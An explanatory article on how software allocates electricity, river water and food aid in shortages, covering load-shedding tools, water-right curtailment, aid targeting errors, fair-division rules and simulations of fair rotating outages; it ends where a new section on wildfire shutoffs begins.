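# Algorithmic allocation of food, water and energy during shortages

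## How software allocates power, water and food in a shortage

Algorithmic allocation is the use of software to decide who receives a scarce good, or to advise the people who decide. In an electricity shortage, the software picks which circuits a utility disconnects. In a drought, it works out which farms and towns must stop drawing from a river. In food aid, it ranks households by need, and the budget determines how far down the ranking rations go. Where a market allocates the good, software matches bids and sets a price. The systems in use are mostly stored lists, spreadsheets, optimisation programs and statistical scores, and very little of this is what most people now call artificial intelligence. In most of them, a person still signs the order or operates the switch.

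### Cutting power

Electricity supply and demand must match at every moment, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances them for most of the state. When reserves run low, ERCOT asks customers to save power, declares up to three levels of emergency and seeks imports from neighbouring grids. If supply still falls short, it orders load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some users to keep demand within supply, as ERCOT explains in *Using Load Shed to Address Shortages in the Generation Supply* (2024). Without load shedding, the whole Texas grid could go dark, and recovery could take many days or even weeks.

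ERCOT's order specifies how much power to cut, say 1,000 megawatts, but not where. Twenty transmission operators divide the total according to their shares of the previous year's peak demand, so an operator with a tenth of the peak sheds 100 megawatts. The MRO, a reliability body for grid companies in the middle of North America, describes a similar arrangement, in which real-time modelling sets the total and preset percentages split it. Australia's national operator, AEMO, also decides how much to cut but not which areas. According to its *Load shedding* factsheet, network companies and governments choose the areas under a plan that each state or territory draws up in advance.

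The utility chooses which circuits to cut. Oracle, a software company, sells utilities a tool that sorts feeders, the lines that carry power out from a substation, into groups. According to Oracle's *Understanding the Load Shed and Restoration Tool*, an operator enters the megawatts to shed and ticks a box if the search may include critical customers, and the software selects groups that fit. Groups with lower rank numbers are cut first. A group's rank changes with the times at which it last lost power and last got it back, so these two times determine how groups take turns. Oracle's *Using the Load Shed and Restoration Tool* explains that the operator then converts the selection into a switching plan and executes the steps, after which the ranks update.

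The usual result is a rotating outage, in which the disconnected circuits change at intervals so that each is off for a short time. In Texas, the target time off for each circuit is 10 to 30 minutes at smaller operators and can be an hour or more at large ones. Some outages do not rotate, and PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, notes that the same area may be without power for the whole interruption.

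The utility stores a priority list, a ranking or set of exemptions that determines which users it cuts first, last or never. The list includes hospitals, fire stations, water plants and similar facilities. ERCOT does not hold this list or know where the critical customers are; they apply to their local distribution company. The American Public Power Association's *Electric System Load Shedding* reprints the criteria used by the utility in Lincoln, Nebraska. That utility puts a facility in the top tier if staff estimate, using their "best judgment", that losing power for more than two hours could have serious consequences for public welfare or safety. Utilities switch off whole circuits, so many customers in California escape rotating outages because they share a circuit with an essential service, according to CPUC (the state's utilities commission).

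Automatic under-frequency disconnection and curtailment work alongside the operator's list. Automatic disconnection uses relays that cut circuits within seconds when grid frequency falls, with no human decision. Lincoln sets its relays to drop 10% of its load at each of three frequency levels. Curtailment is an order or signal to a user to take less power or water than they are otherwise entitled to. *Balancing of Electric Supply & Demand*, from the Arkansas utility Conway Corp, explains that many large commercial customers curtail voluntarily in an emergency, but the utility sometimes still has to shed load. If Entergy, a utility in the southern United States, does not shed enough load in time, its regional grid operator will do so, according to Entergy's *Understanding load shed*.

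### Stopping diversions from a river

The Scott River in northern California has a legal minimum flow, which protects salmon and related fish. The State Water Resources Control Board, the state's water rights regulator, measures the flow at a single gauge near Fort Jones and compares it with a table of minimums. These are 150 cubic feet per second in May, 125 for the first 23 days of June, 50 in July and 30 in August. The Board's *Order Imposing Water Right Curtailment and Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes how a regulation sorts the valley's water rights into nine priority groups for cuts when the river is too low. Group 1, the rights that date from after a 1980 court decree, loses water first, and Group 9, the groundwater rights, loses it last.

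On the evening of 20 May 2026 the flow dropped below the minimum. The next day the board reinstated curtailment for Groups 1 to 8, which cover all surface water. The river rose within two days, and the board eased the restrictions in two steps. By 3 June the flow had fallen to 124, just below the June minimum of 125, and all surface diversions had to stop again. The rules for restarting differ by rank. Group 8 may divert without notice or approval when the flow is high enough. Groups 1 to 6 must check the gauge every 12 hours and, when the June flow is between 125 and 175, ask the board for a specific amount.

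Right holders who file the paperwork can still take water for drinking and washing where there is no other source, for the minimum needs of livestock, and for uses that return the water to the stream. Violators risk fines of up to $10,000 a day plus $3,000 for each acre-foot they take. A holder who objects has 30 days to petition for reconsideration. The June order went to holders whose rights the board's 2024 order had missed because of reporting errors, administrative errors or changes in the rights. The board cannot use a ranking to restrict rights that are missing from the list.

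A single gauge is not enough for the Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta watershed, which drains 40% of California, so the State Water Board built a spreadsheet, documented in its *Water Unavailability Methodology for the Delta Watershed* (2023). The spreadsheet estimates the flow the rivers would have without dams and diversions, adds up the use that right holders have reported, ranks those demands from most senior to most junior, and finds the priority at which the water runs out. Small settings can change which rights are curtailed. In autumn 2021 the board curtailed a right if the available water could not meet its full demand; from February 2022 it did so only if no water at all remained at that priority. The board used the method from August 2021 to April 2023, according to its web page *Water Unavailability Methodology for the Delta Watershed, 2021-2023*, and the emergency regulation behind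 it has expired.

### Ranking households for food aid

In Lebanon, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) and its refugee agency, UNHCR, jointly give cash to Syrian refugees. They use a yearly survey to estimate need and an econometric formula to rank refugees by vulnerability, with allowance for protection risks. For November 2025 to April 2026, WFP counted 838,000 eligible refugees but had money for only 422,000, so the cut-off fell about halfway down the eligible population. Families below it could normally appeal, but WFP suspended appeals in April 2025 for lack of funds. These families can still complain and receive counselling, but they will not be reconsidered for inclusion.

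WFP ran a separate food parcel programme for Lebanese citizens in the same year, and the appeal process worked in that programme. Staff assessed 97,100 households, chose 21,100, told all of them the result by text message, and added about 2,600 more after appeals.

A cut-off can also start from an estimate of need. *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis* (Baliki, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier cut in the Lebanese programme, from 58,501 households to 25,160. Funding cuts and shifting priorities forced the reduction, but WFP based the new number on an estimate of how many households consumed less than a minimum basket worth $71 per person a month.

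### Matching bids

An exchange allocates supplies by price rather than by a list of deserving users. Sellers state the lowest price they will take and buyers the highest they will pay. The software sorts the offers from lowest to highest and the bids from highest to lowest, then matches them for as long as the bid is at least as high as the offer. In an invented example, a drought leaves 80 units of water for sale at $100 or more a unit. An almond grower bids $500 a unit for 40 units, a dairy $350 for 40 and a rice farmer $150 for 40. The grower and the dairy get all the water they bid for, the rice farmer gets none, and the price settles between $150 and $350 a unit, depending on the exchange's rules.

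Wholesale electricity markets work on a similar principle, although retailers usually buy on behalf of households. If demand exceeds the supply offered, the price typically stops at a ceiling and the grid operator goes back to disconnecting circuits.

### The parts of an allocation system

All four decisions require an estimate of supply and need, a rule that ranks recipients or divides the supply, a device or list for carrying out the result, and some way to appeal or override it. An override is any way for a person or body to stop, change or reverse the system's decision.

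| Part | Power in Texas | Scott River | Refugees in Lebanon | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Generation and demand in real time | Flow at one gauge, minimum flow by date | Yearly survey, agency budget | Offers and bids |
| Rule | Share of last year's peak, then the utility's order of circuits | Nine priority groups | Formula, with a cut-off where the money ends | Highest bids first |
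| Device or list | Switches, critical-load list | Orders to right holders | List of payment cards | Record of trades |
| Appeal or override | Utility staff change the plan | Exceptions, petition within 30 days | No appeal since April 2025 | Price ceiling, halt to trading |

The last row largely reflects how much time there is to challenge a decision. A petition takes weeks, while a rotating outage may last half an hour, so on a grid only operators can override an allocation, and customers can only complain afterwards.

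### Four kinds of system

A fixed rule is a set of steps written in advance, such as "go down the list until the total reaches the target". One example is categorical scoring, which ranks households by how many preset vulnerability criteria they meet. UNHCR documents a scheme for Lebanese households that uses eight profiles, including single parents, elderly heads of household and people with disabilities. A household that fits at least three is eligible.

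People give an optimiser a goal and some limits, and it searches for the allocation that comes closest to the goal. Survalent's *Rotational Load Shedding* (2025), a brochure for a rival to Oracle's tool, describes software that lets the operator choose among three modes. It can work through the list in order, start with the circuits that have gone longest without being switched, or run an optimiser that gets as near as possible to the target. If the operator must shed 20 megawatts from four circuits of 9, 8, 7 and 12 megawatts, list order cuts the first three and sheds 24. The optimiser cuts the second and fourth and sheds exactly 20. Fewer people lose power overall, but an optimiser with no other goal would choose the same two circuits every time that order came. The brochure gives no figures on which mode utilities use.

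In *Drought water right curtailment analysis for California's Eel River*, Lord, Magnuson-Skeels and colleagues (2018) wrote California's two main water-rights doctrines as a pair of linear programmes, a standard type of optimisation problem. The first divides water among riparian users, whose land touches the stream and who share a shortage in proportion. The second divides what is left among appropriative users, whose rank depends on the date of their claim, by penalising shortages more heavily for older rights. The State Water Board later adapted the tool for the Russian River and, according to its *Supply and Demand Assessment (SDA)*, used it to allocate water across 28 sub-basins in the drought of 2021 and 2022.

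Statistical prediction estimates something that nobody has measured for each person. The main example is the proxy means test, a score that predicts a household's poverty or hunger from easily observed traits, such as its size or the schooling of its head. Analysts fit the score to a survey sample and then apply it to everyone on the register. In *Concerns Regarding the Use of Outcome Indicators During the Targeting Process* (2025), WFP tells staff to select households by such predictors, or by criteria that communities have validated, and to reserve direct measures of outcomes for monitoring. The score may be an ordinary regression or a machine-learning model, and in either case it does not change during use unless analysts refit it.

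A learned controller goes further, using machine learning to work out which action to take in each situation and then taking it. It learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. For load shedding, river curtailment and food aid, such controllers are still studied mostly in simulation. Neither Oracle nor Survalent describes one in its product.

Fixed rules therefore dominate on the grid, with optimisers as an option. They also dominate in water, where users are ranked by seniority and software mostly does the arithmetic. Exchanges use optimisers, whatever software the bidders use. In food aid, an evaluation by WFP (2026) found that communities themselves still choose the recipients most often, without an algorithm, while statistical scores and mixtures of the two methods are spreading.

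### Counting mistakes

Aid agencies distinguish targeting from prioritisation. Targeting means selecting the areas, households or people that qualify for assistance. Prioritisation means choosing among those who qualify when there is not enough for all of them. Either decision can leave out a person who should receive help (an exclusion error) or give help to a person who should not receive it (an inclusion error).

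In an invented example, five of ten households need help because they spend less than $70 per person a month, but the agency can afford to help only four. It cannot see what households actually spend, so it chooses the four with the lowest spending predicted by a proxy means test.

| Household | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual spending ($) | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 68 | 75 | 90 | 110 | 140 | 200 |
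| Predicted spending ($) | 45 | 85 | 48 | 62 | 74 | 58 | 80 | 95 | 120 | 170 |
| Receives aid | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

One of the four recipients, household 6, does not need the aid, so the inclusion error is 25%. Two of the five needy households, numbers 2 and 5, get nothing, so the exclusion error is 40%.

WFP's *Methodological Note on Targeting Errors Measurement* (2025) would count the second figure differently. Even a perfect ranking would have stopped at household 4, so household 5 is "excluded by design" and drops out of the calculation. That leaves one miss among the four households the agency meant to reach, an exclusion error of 25%. WFP sensibly wants the rate to measure the method and not the budget, so it asks offices to report separately the share of needy households excluded by design, here 20%. The error rate alone can be low even when a programme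 turns away half the people who qualify.

The counts also don't measure how poor the missing households are. *Measuring the Performance of Targeting Methods*, a chapter in the World Bank's *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, gives an example of ten people, four of them poor, and a programme with room for two. If the programme serves the two poorest, the exclusion error against the poverty line is 50% and the inclusion error is zero. If it serves the other two poor people instead, both figures stay the same. The difference appears only in the exclusion error for the poorest fifth, which is zero in the first case and 100% in the second.

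River managers face a similar pair of mistakes. Lord and colleagues call it a false curtailment when a user has to stop taking water although it is available, and a false promise when a user may continue although it is not. A larger safety margin in the flow estimate produces more false curtailments and fewer false promises.

### Five ideas of fairness

A perfect estimate would still leave open what the rule should aim at. Five answers compete:

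- Equal shares: everyone bears the same part of the shortage.
- Greatest total benefit: the supply goes where it does the most good in sum.
- Greatest need first: the worst-off come before everyone else.
- Prior entitlement: whoever held the earlier or stronger right keeps the supply.
- Ability to pay: the supply goes to whoever offers the most money.

Utilities that seek the greatest total benefit usually need a value of lost load, which is an estimate in money of the harm caused by each unit of electricity not supplied. Most systems in use combine several principles. Rotating outages spread the burden equally but exempt listed hospitals, and the Scott River order gives priority to older water rights but makes an exception for drinking water.

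The choice of rule changes how much water users get. Lord and colleagues applied both California doctrines to an imaginary river with 44.8 units of water and 11 users who wanted 77 units in total. Proportional sharing gave every user between 31% and 70% of what they wanted. Strict seniority supplied five users in full, four in part and two not at all. The user with the newest right, on a headwater stream, wanted 10 units and received 3.1 under proportional sharing and none under seniority.

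## What the mathematics of fair division shows

Economists call a shortage a claims problem, meaning that people's claims on a supply add up to more than there is. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys the research, which began with bankrupt firms and their creditors. The mathematics shows who gains and who loses under each rule for dividing the supply, but it cannot determine which rule is fair.

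In a shortage, n users have claims c₁ to cₙ whose sum, C, is larger than the supply, E. A rule turns these numbers into awards x₁ to xₙ that add up to E, and each award must be between zero and the user's claim. For example, if three users claim 1, 2 and 3 units from a supply of 5, the shortage is one unit.

### Rules for a supply that can be split

The proportional rule gives everyone the same fraction of their claim: xᵢ = cᵢ × E/C. Here the fraction is five sixths, so the users get 0.83, 1.67 and 2.5 units. California's riparian users share a river this way during a shortage.

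Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. Each award is xᵢ = min(cᵢ, λ), with λ chosen so that the awards add up to E. Here λ is 2 and the awards are 1, 2 and 2, so the largest user bears the whole shortage.

The constrained equal losses rule takes the same amount from each user, but never more than that user claimed. If three users claim 1, 2 and 3 units and only 5 are available, each gives up a third of a unit, which leaves them with 0.67, 1.67 and 2.67.

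The three rules differ little here because the shortage is mild. If the supply falls to 3, the proportional rule gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5, equal awards gives 1 to each, and equal losses gives 0, 1 and 2. The smallest user gets its full claim under equal awards and nothing under equal losses.

Researchers compare rules by the properties they satisfy. *Historical claims problems* (2025) lists some basic ones: users with equal claims get equal awards, a user with a larger claim receives and loses at least as much as one with a smaller claim, and multiplying the supply and all claims by the same number multiplies all awards by that number. All three rules satisfy these properties, so these properties don't distinguish between them. Strict seniority fails the first, because two farms with equal claims but different dates can get different amounts.

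The rules also differ in how much a user can gain by exaggerating a claim. If the largest user claims 6 units instead of 3, its proportional award rises from 2.5 to 3.33, but its equal award stays at 2. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) describes a compromise that first gives everyone an amount equal to the smallest claim, then divides the rest proportionally. If the second step uses the claims still unmet, the awards in the original example are 1, 1.67 and 2.33.

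### Rules that count benefits

Claims rules depend only on amounts. Another family of rules starts with the benefit uᵢ that each user gets from an award, and the simplest maximises the weighted sum w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ. If every unit does equal good and all weights are equal, every full division of the 5 units scores the same. If the weights stay equal but each unit prevents a loss of $2 for the first user, $3 for the second and $10 for the third, the largest total is $36, from awards of 0, 2 and 3.

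Leximin sorts the benefits of each possible division from lowest to highest and picks the division with the highest minimum. If two divisions tie, it compares the second-lowest benefit, and so on. For example, it prefers giving three recipients 1, 2 and 2 units to giving them 1, 1 and 3. *The Lexmax Rule for Bankruptcy Problems* reports that, for a supply that can be split, leximin on awards always gives the same result as constrained equal awards, and applying the same kind of comparison to losses gives constrained equal losses. The designer therefore still has to decide whether to compare what people get or what they go without.

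Between the plain sum and leximin lies a whole range of rules. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, analyse the alpha-fairness family, which maximises

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1.

The number α, zero or larger, measures aversion to inequality. The higher it is, the more a gain counts when it goes to someone who has little. At α = 0 the formula is the plain sum. At α = 1 it is called proportional fairness, and as α grows without limit it approaches max-min fairness, which puts the worst-off first. Despite the similar names, proportional fairness matches the proportional rule in a divisible claims problem only if each user's logarithm is weighted by the size of the claim.

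With the dollar figures above, the family gives these awards:

| α | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | $36.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3 | $35.20 |
| 1 or more | 1 | 2 | 2 | $28.00 |

At α = 1 the dollar values do not affect the division, because the logarithm of 10x is the logarithm of x plus a constant, which does not change which division is best. Users with high dollar values get more than they would if all values were equal when α is below 1, and they tend to get less when α is above 1, although in this example the limits on what users 1 and 2 can take hide the latter effect.

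Choosing α is the hard part. In *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026) review fairness rules for local power networks and note that it is unclear which value to use, or how much changing it alters the allocation.

### The price of fairness

Bertsimas and his co-authors define the price of fairness as the total benefit lost divided by the largest possible total. In the table, moving from α = 0 to α = 1 lowers the total benefit by $8 from its maximum of $36, so the price of fairness is 22%.

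When all users have the same maximum benefit, the upper bound on the price of fairness rises with α and with the number of users, n. It is 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness and 1 − 4n/(n+1)² for max-min fairness. These bounds are 8.6% and 11% with two users, and 81% and 96% with 100 users. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) later lowered the two-user bound for proportional fairness to 6.7%.

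The price of fairness comes close to these limits when some users need far more of the resource than others for the same benefit. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of a data network in which some flows use a single link and others use every link. Giving a long flow one unit of capacity takes a unit from every short flow. A farm at the end of a leaky canal would have a similar effect in an irrigation district.

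If the users' maximum benefits differ, the price of fairness can be even higher. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that it peaks when one user can gain a great deal and all the others very little, for example when one factory shares a supply with many homes and benefits are measured in money. These are worst cases, so little can be inferred from them about a typical grid. De Carvalho and colleagues found that few studies of fairer schemes on local networks calculate the actual price, so it remains mostly unknown.

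### Why electricity is hard to divide

Water and food budgets can be divided into almost any fractions, although half a ration may not be enough to live on. An electrical circuit is either on or off, so a utility cannot use a switch to supply a street with 83% of its demand, and many appliances do not work at all on part of the power they need.

In the example, there is enough electricity for any two of the three users at once, but not for all three. Users 2 and 3 together take 5 units, users 1 and 3 take 4, and users 1 and 2 take 3. An optimiser that maximises the electricity delivered therefore connects users 2 and 3, so user 1 gets nothing, user 2 gets 2 units and user 3 gets 3.

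User 1, the smallest user, gets no electricity under this rule for as long as the shortage lasts. To connect user 1, the operator would have to disconnect a larger user, giving up 2 or 3 units to deliver 1. Without a fairness goal, the optimiser produces the same result every hour.

A grid therefore has to rotate power among users to be fair. If each of the three pairs is on for a third of the time, each user has power for two thirds of the time, and the three receive 0.67, 1.33 and 2 units on average. Proportional sharing would have met five sixths of each user's demand, but because users can only be switched on or off, no schedule can give each of them power for more than two thirds of the time.

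| Rule | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (divisible) | 0.83 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 5 |
| Constrained equal awards (divisible) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Largest total (on/off) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Equal connection time (on/off) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 |
| Near-equal supply (on/off) | 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 3.4 |

### Finding the best rotation

With three users, the best rotation is easy to see. For larger numbers, *Time and Supply Fairness in Electricity Distribution using k-times bin packing* (Baghel, Ravsky and Segal-Halevi, 2026) extends and corrects a method that first appeared in 2023.

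It builds on bin packing, the classic problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few containers as possible. The items are the users' demands and the size of each container is the supply. Ordinary bin packing puts each user in one group and switches the groups on in turn. The example needs two groups, such as {2, 3} and {1}, so everyone has power half the time. The new method does better by letting users belong to several groups:

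1. Choose a whole number k, here 2.
2. Write the list of demands k times in a row: 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3.
3. Take the demands in order. Put each into the first group that has room for it and does not already contain that user. If there is no such group, open a new one.
4. Count the groups, q, and switch each one on for 1/q of the time. Every user is then on for k/q of the time.

On the first pass, users 1 and 2 go into group A, and user 3 does not fit there, so it opens group B. On the second pass, user 1 is already in A, so it joins B. User 2 is also already in A but does not fit in B, so it opens group C, and user 3 joins it there. Each user is now in two of the three groups, so everyone is served two thirds of the time. The order of the list matters. If it is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, the same procedure produces four groups, and everyone is back to being served half the time.

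Baghel and colleagues prove that some finite k always gives the best possible rotation for equal time, and that the largest k anyone could need depends only on the number of users. Six households with demands of 4, 2, 5, 3, 2 and 1 and a supply of 9 need k = 9. The schedule has 17 groups, uses all the supply and keeps everyone on for 9/17 of the time, which no smaller k achieves. The proven limit on k grows fast, to 320 for ten users and about 57 million for twenty. The simple procedure above is therefore a shortcut, and for large cases it needs at most about 1.5 + 1/(5k) times the smallest possible number of groups. It is fast, and the researchers ran it on demand data from Nigerian homes.

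The method relies on strong assumptions, including that a user gets no benefit from receiving less than their full demand and that emergency power covers any error in the demand forecast. It also needs a separate switch for each user. A utility that can switch only whole circuits would have to treat each circuit as one user, so equal time would mean equal time per circuit, whether the circuit serves fifty homes or five hundred.

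### Leximin and the shape of the network

Even the simplest form of the problem is hard to solve exactly. *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether every household can have power at least half the time, which means no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem gets larger. The proof sets supply at exactly half the total demand. Every household can then have power half the time only if the households can be split into two groups with equal demand, and finding such a split is a well-known hard problem.

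If the network branches like a tree from the power station, an algorithm can approximate the leximin schedule to within any chosen margin. Its running time grows only moderately as the network gets larger or the margin smaller. The algorithm gives each household a weight and looks for the connectable set with the largest total weight. It repeats this with different weights and combines the sets into a schedule. It therefore uses a series of weighted sums to approximate leximin, although the two are rival ideas of fairness.

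The tree matters because power has to pass through one place to reach another. Hartman and colleagues give an example of three households that each need 2 units from a supply of 4. Household 2 sits behind household 1 on the same line, and household 3 has its own line. Without the network constraint, each could have power two thirds of the time. But household 2 can have power only while household 1 does, so households 2 and 3 cannot both be on, because all three would then need power and the supply covers only two. The best schedule gives households 2 and 3 power half the time each and household 1 power all the time, purely because of its position. The paper leaves priorities such as hospitals mostly to future work.

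### Equal time or equal supply

Equal time gives user 3 three times as much electricity as user 1. To receive equal amounts of electricity, smaller users must be on for longer. If two users have demands of 3 and 5 units and the total supply is 5, only one can be on at a time. If each is on for half the time, they get 1.5 and 2.5 units. If the smaller user is on for five eighths of the time and the larger one for three eighths, each gets 1.875 units.

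In the three-user example, Baghel and colleagues first give everyone exactly the same amount, which is 1 unit each because user 1 cannot take any more. A better allocation keeps user 1 on all the time and rotates the other two, with user 2 on for three fifths of the time and user 3 for two fifths. User 1 still gets 1 unit, and users 2 and 3 now get 1.2 each.

Maximising only the minimum would miss some improvements of this kind. Suppose the demands are 5, 4 and 1 and the supply is 6. The smallest user can never get more than 1 unit, so a schedule that gives the largest user 1 unit and the middle user 3.2 already has the highest possible minimum. Leximin then maximises the second-lowest award, which gives the largest and middle users about 2.2 units each.

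Equal supply is also harder to compute. The paper proves that the number of users alone does not limit how many repetitions are needed. Even two users can require arbitrarily many if their demands are large numbers with no common factor, such as 500 and 501. The paper therefore offers four shortcut methods that are not guaranteed to find the best answer.

The choice between equal time and equal supply depends on what people use electricity for. Equal time suits people who mainly need light or a fan for as many hours as their neighbours. Equal supply treats power more like a common stock in which everyone has the same share. It favours users with small demands, who are not always poor, since a wealthy couple may need less power than a large family in a badly insulated home.

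### Value of lost load as a fairness choice

The $2, $3 and $10 in the example are values of lost load. User 1 is a poor household, user 2 a richer household and user 3 a workshop. If the supply lasts an hour and the planner wants to avoid as much financial loss as possible, the best pair is again users 2 and 3, which avoids a loss of $36.

The poor household is now at a disadvantage both because its demand is small and because each unit counts for less. Even if it needed 2 units, like its richer neighbour, its loss would be $4 against $6 and it would still be the one without power. Analysts who estimate the value of electricity from what people would pay to avoid an outage will get a low figure for a household with little money, however badly it needs the power. An instruction to minimise the cost of an outage therefore includes a decision about whose losses count most. Bertsimas and colleagues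 make a similar point about air traffic, where minimising the total cost of delays ignores how much a single airline may have to bear.

The best defence of the money total is that those who gain can compensate those who lose. Compared with equal time, connecting users 2 and 3 for the whole hour avoids a further $10.67 in losses overall but leaves the poor household $1.33 worse off. The other two could pay it $2, and all three would be better off than under equal time. Where such payments are possible, Bertsimas and colleagues regard the total as the only acceptable measure of efficiency. But this defence depends on somebody actually paying, and their framework is meant for cases where payment is not feasible.

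One alternative is to weight losses by need, so that the planner multiplies a poor household's losses by some factor before adding them up. In the example, a factor of 2 raises the poor household's weighted hourly loss from $2 to $4, which is still below the neighbour's $6, so the allocation doesn't change. A factor of 4 raises it to $8, so the poor household has power for the whole hour and the neighbour has none. When connections are all or nothing, a weight can have no effect or move the outage to someone else.

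A minimum guarantee works more gradually. De Carvalho and colleagues describe threshold rules, some of which put fairness first for users below a set level and otherwise maximise the total. If everyone must have power for at least half the hour, the best schedule keeps the workshop on for the full hour and each household on for half of it.

| Rule | Poor household | Richer household | Workshop | Losses avoided | Price in money |
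|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest money total | 0% | 100% | 100% | $36.00 | 0% |
| Need weight of 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | $32.00 | 11% |
| Guarantee of half the time | 50% | 50% | 100% | $34.00 | 6% |
| Equal time | 67% | 67% | 67% | $25.33 | 30% |

The percentage under each user is the share of the hour for which that user has power. A guarantee works only if the supply can meet it, and checking whether everyone can have power half the time is the problem that Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi proved hard.

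The price of fairness also depends on the unit of measurement. For equal time, it is 30% in money but 20% in electricity, because equal time delivers 4 units instead of 5. It is zero when measured by the number of users with power at any moment, because two have power either way. A planner who reports only the figure in money has therefore chosen the measure that makes equal time look worst.

### When ignoring total harm hurts the poor

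A serious objection to rules that put equality first is that they can hurt the poor households they are meant to protect. If user 3 were the neighbourhood's water pump instead of a workshop, equal time would switch it off for a third of every hour. The poor household's taps would run dry, though the richer one might have a tank. The $10 would then stand for harm to many people, some of them poor, and the rule would ignore it. Priority lists deal with obvious cases, such as hospitals and water plants, but may omit a bakery or a cold store.

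Equality can also waste supply. The near-equal division delivers only 3.4 of the 5 available units. User 2, which could be a poor family with high demand, gets 1.2 units, less than under equal time and much less than the 2 it gets when the operator maximises the total. Baghel and colleagues note a related problem with an earlier model that uses the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to spread cuts more evenly across a grid. Using that model may increase both the total load shed and the cost.

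This objection applies most strongly to leximin, which allows any loss to better-off users for even the smallest gain to the worst-off one. It would rank an allocation of 1, 1 and 1 above one of 0.99, 2 and 2, even if all three users were poor.

The objection is a good reason to count total harm, but not necessarily to count it in money. The pump would also matter more than a single home if harm were measured in hours without water or the number of people affected. The guarantee of half the time does well on this test too, because it keeps the pump running for the whole hour and still gives both households some power.

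## What simulations of fairer allocation found

Researchers usually test fair rules on computer models before anyone tries them in a real shortage. They take a model grid or a set of past records, apply several rules to the same shortage, and compare who goes without and how much total supply gets through. In most of the tests that report a figure, the fairer plan reduced the total supply delivered by a few per cent or less. However, many of the tests measure fairness between points on a network, and one point may serve a village while another serves half a city.

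### Disconnecting homes one at a time

Switching off whole districts wastes electricity. If a grid is 100 kilowatt-hours short and the utility disconnects a district that uses 150, then 50 kilowatt-hours go unused. Oluwasuji, Malik and colleagues simulated a grid where the operator can switch each home separately (*Algorithms for Fair Load Shedding in Developing Countries*, 2018). They had in mind a meter add-on that works over the mobile phone network and would cost less than $10 if mass-produced.

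The researchers could not find records of household demand in Nigeria, the country they wanted to model, so they used 13 summer weeks of data from 372 homes in Austin, Texas, where summers are about as warm. They kept only the data for appliances common in both countries, such as refrigerators, lights and air conditioners.

The simulations compared four simple procedures for choosing which homes lose power. One sorts homes into random groups, each large enough that disconnecting it covers the shortage, and disconnects the group with the fewest past disconnections. The other three use a queue, in which no home loses power again until all the others have had a turn. The first queue starts with the largest consumers, the second is in random order, and the third starts with the homes that need power least at that hour.

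| Procedure | Most cuts to any home | Gap between most and fewest cuts | Total discomfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 317 | 180 | 49,048 |
| Queue, largest consumers first | 202 | 1 | 48,830 |
| Queue, random order | 233 | 1 | 53,073 |
| Queue, least need first | 257 | 1 | 52,803 |

All three queues spread the cuts almost perfectly. Starting with the homes that needed power least caused 8% more total discomfort than starting with the largest consumers. Each cut caused less discomfort, but those homes were using little power at that hour, so the operator had to cut more of them to cover the same shortage.

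Homes that lose power equally often can still get unequal service, because losing power while cooking dinner is worse than losing it while asleep. In a second study, *Solving the fair electric load shedding problem in developing countries* (2019), the same researchers therefore built two optimisers. Both use a comfort score, which is a home's usual consumption at a given hour divided by its own weekly peak. Every home therefore scores 1 at its peak hour, however much electricity it uses. One optimiser maximises total comfort and the other the electricity delivered. Both must keep every home connected for at least 21 hours a day and meet a minimum share of each home's comfort and demand.

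In a simulation of 367 Nigerian homes over 13 weeks, the worst-served home received 83% of its demand under the optimiser that maximises supply and 78% under the one that maximises comfort. Under the four simple procedures, the worst-served home received between 35% and 68%. The gap in connection time between the best and worst home was up to 123 hours under the optimisers, compared with one hour under the queues. But even the home with the fewest hours under either optimiser was connected for longer than any home under a queue.

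Fairness does not seem to have reduced supply here, since the optimiser that maximises supply also delivered the most electricity. The size of its lead is unclear, because the results table puts two of the queues only about 0.2% behind it, while the text puts all the simple procedures at least 3.6% behind. Further tests on 414 American homes and 1,000 simulated ones gave a lead of about 3%. But these figures compare a good optimiser that has fairness guarantees with crude procedures that lack them. To measure how much fairness reduces supply, Oluwasuji and colleagues would have had to run the same optimiser without its guarantees. The closest they came was to compare their two optimisers, which showed that aiming for comfort instead of supply delivered 0.6% less electricity and raised total comfort by 3.8%.

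The simulated shortage was also mild. Every home had power for at least 21 hours a day, whereas the researchers describe places where homes go without power for days or weeks. At the highest level of forecast error tested, the supply optimiser could guarantee each home 71% of its demand instead of 80%.

The fairness measure gives every household equal weight, so a family of eight counts the same as a person living alone. A home with steady consumption gets a comfort score close to 1 at every hour, so a household could improve its position by leaving appliances on all night. The score also cannot distinguish a breathing machine from any other small load. Oluwasuji and colleagues suggest asking households about such needs by text message, with some incentive to answer truthfully.

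### Power lines switched off to prevent wildfire

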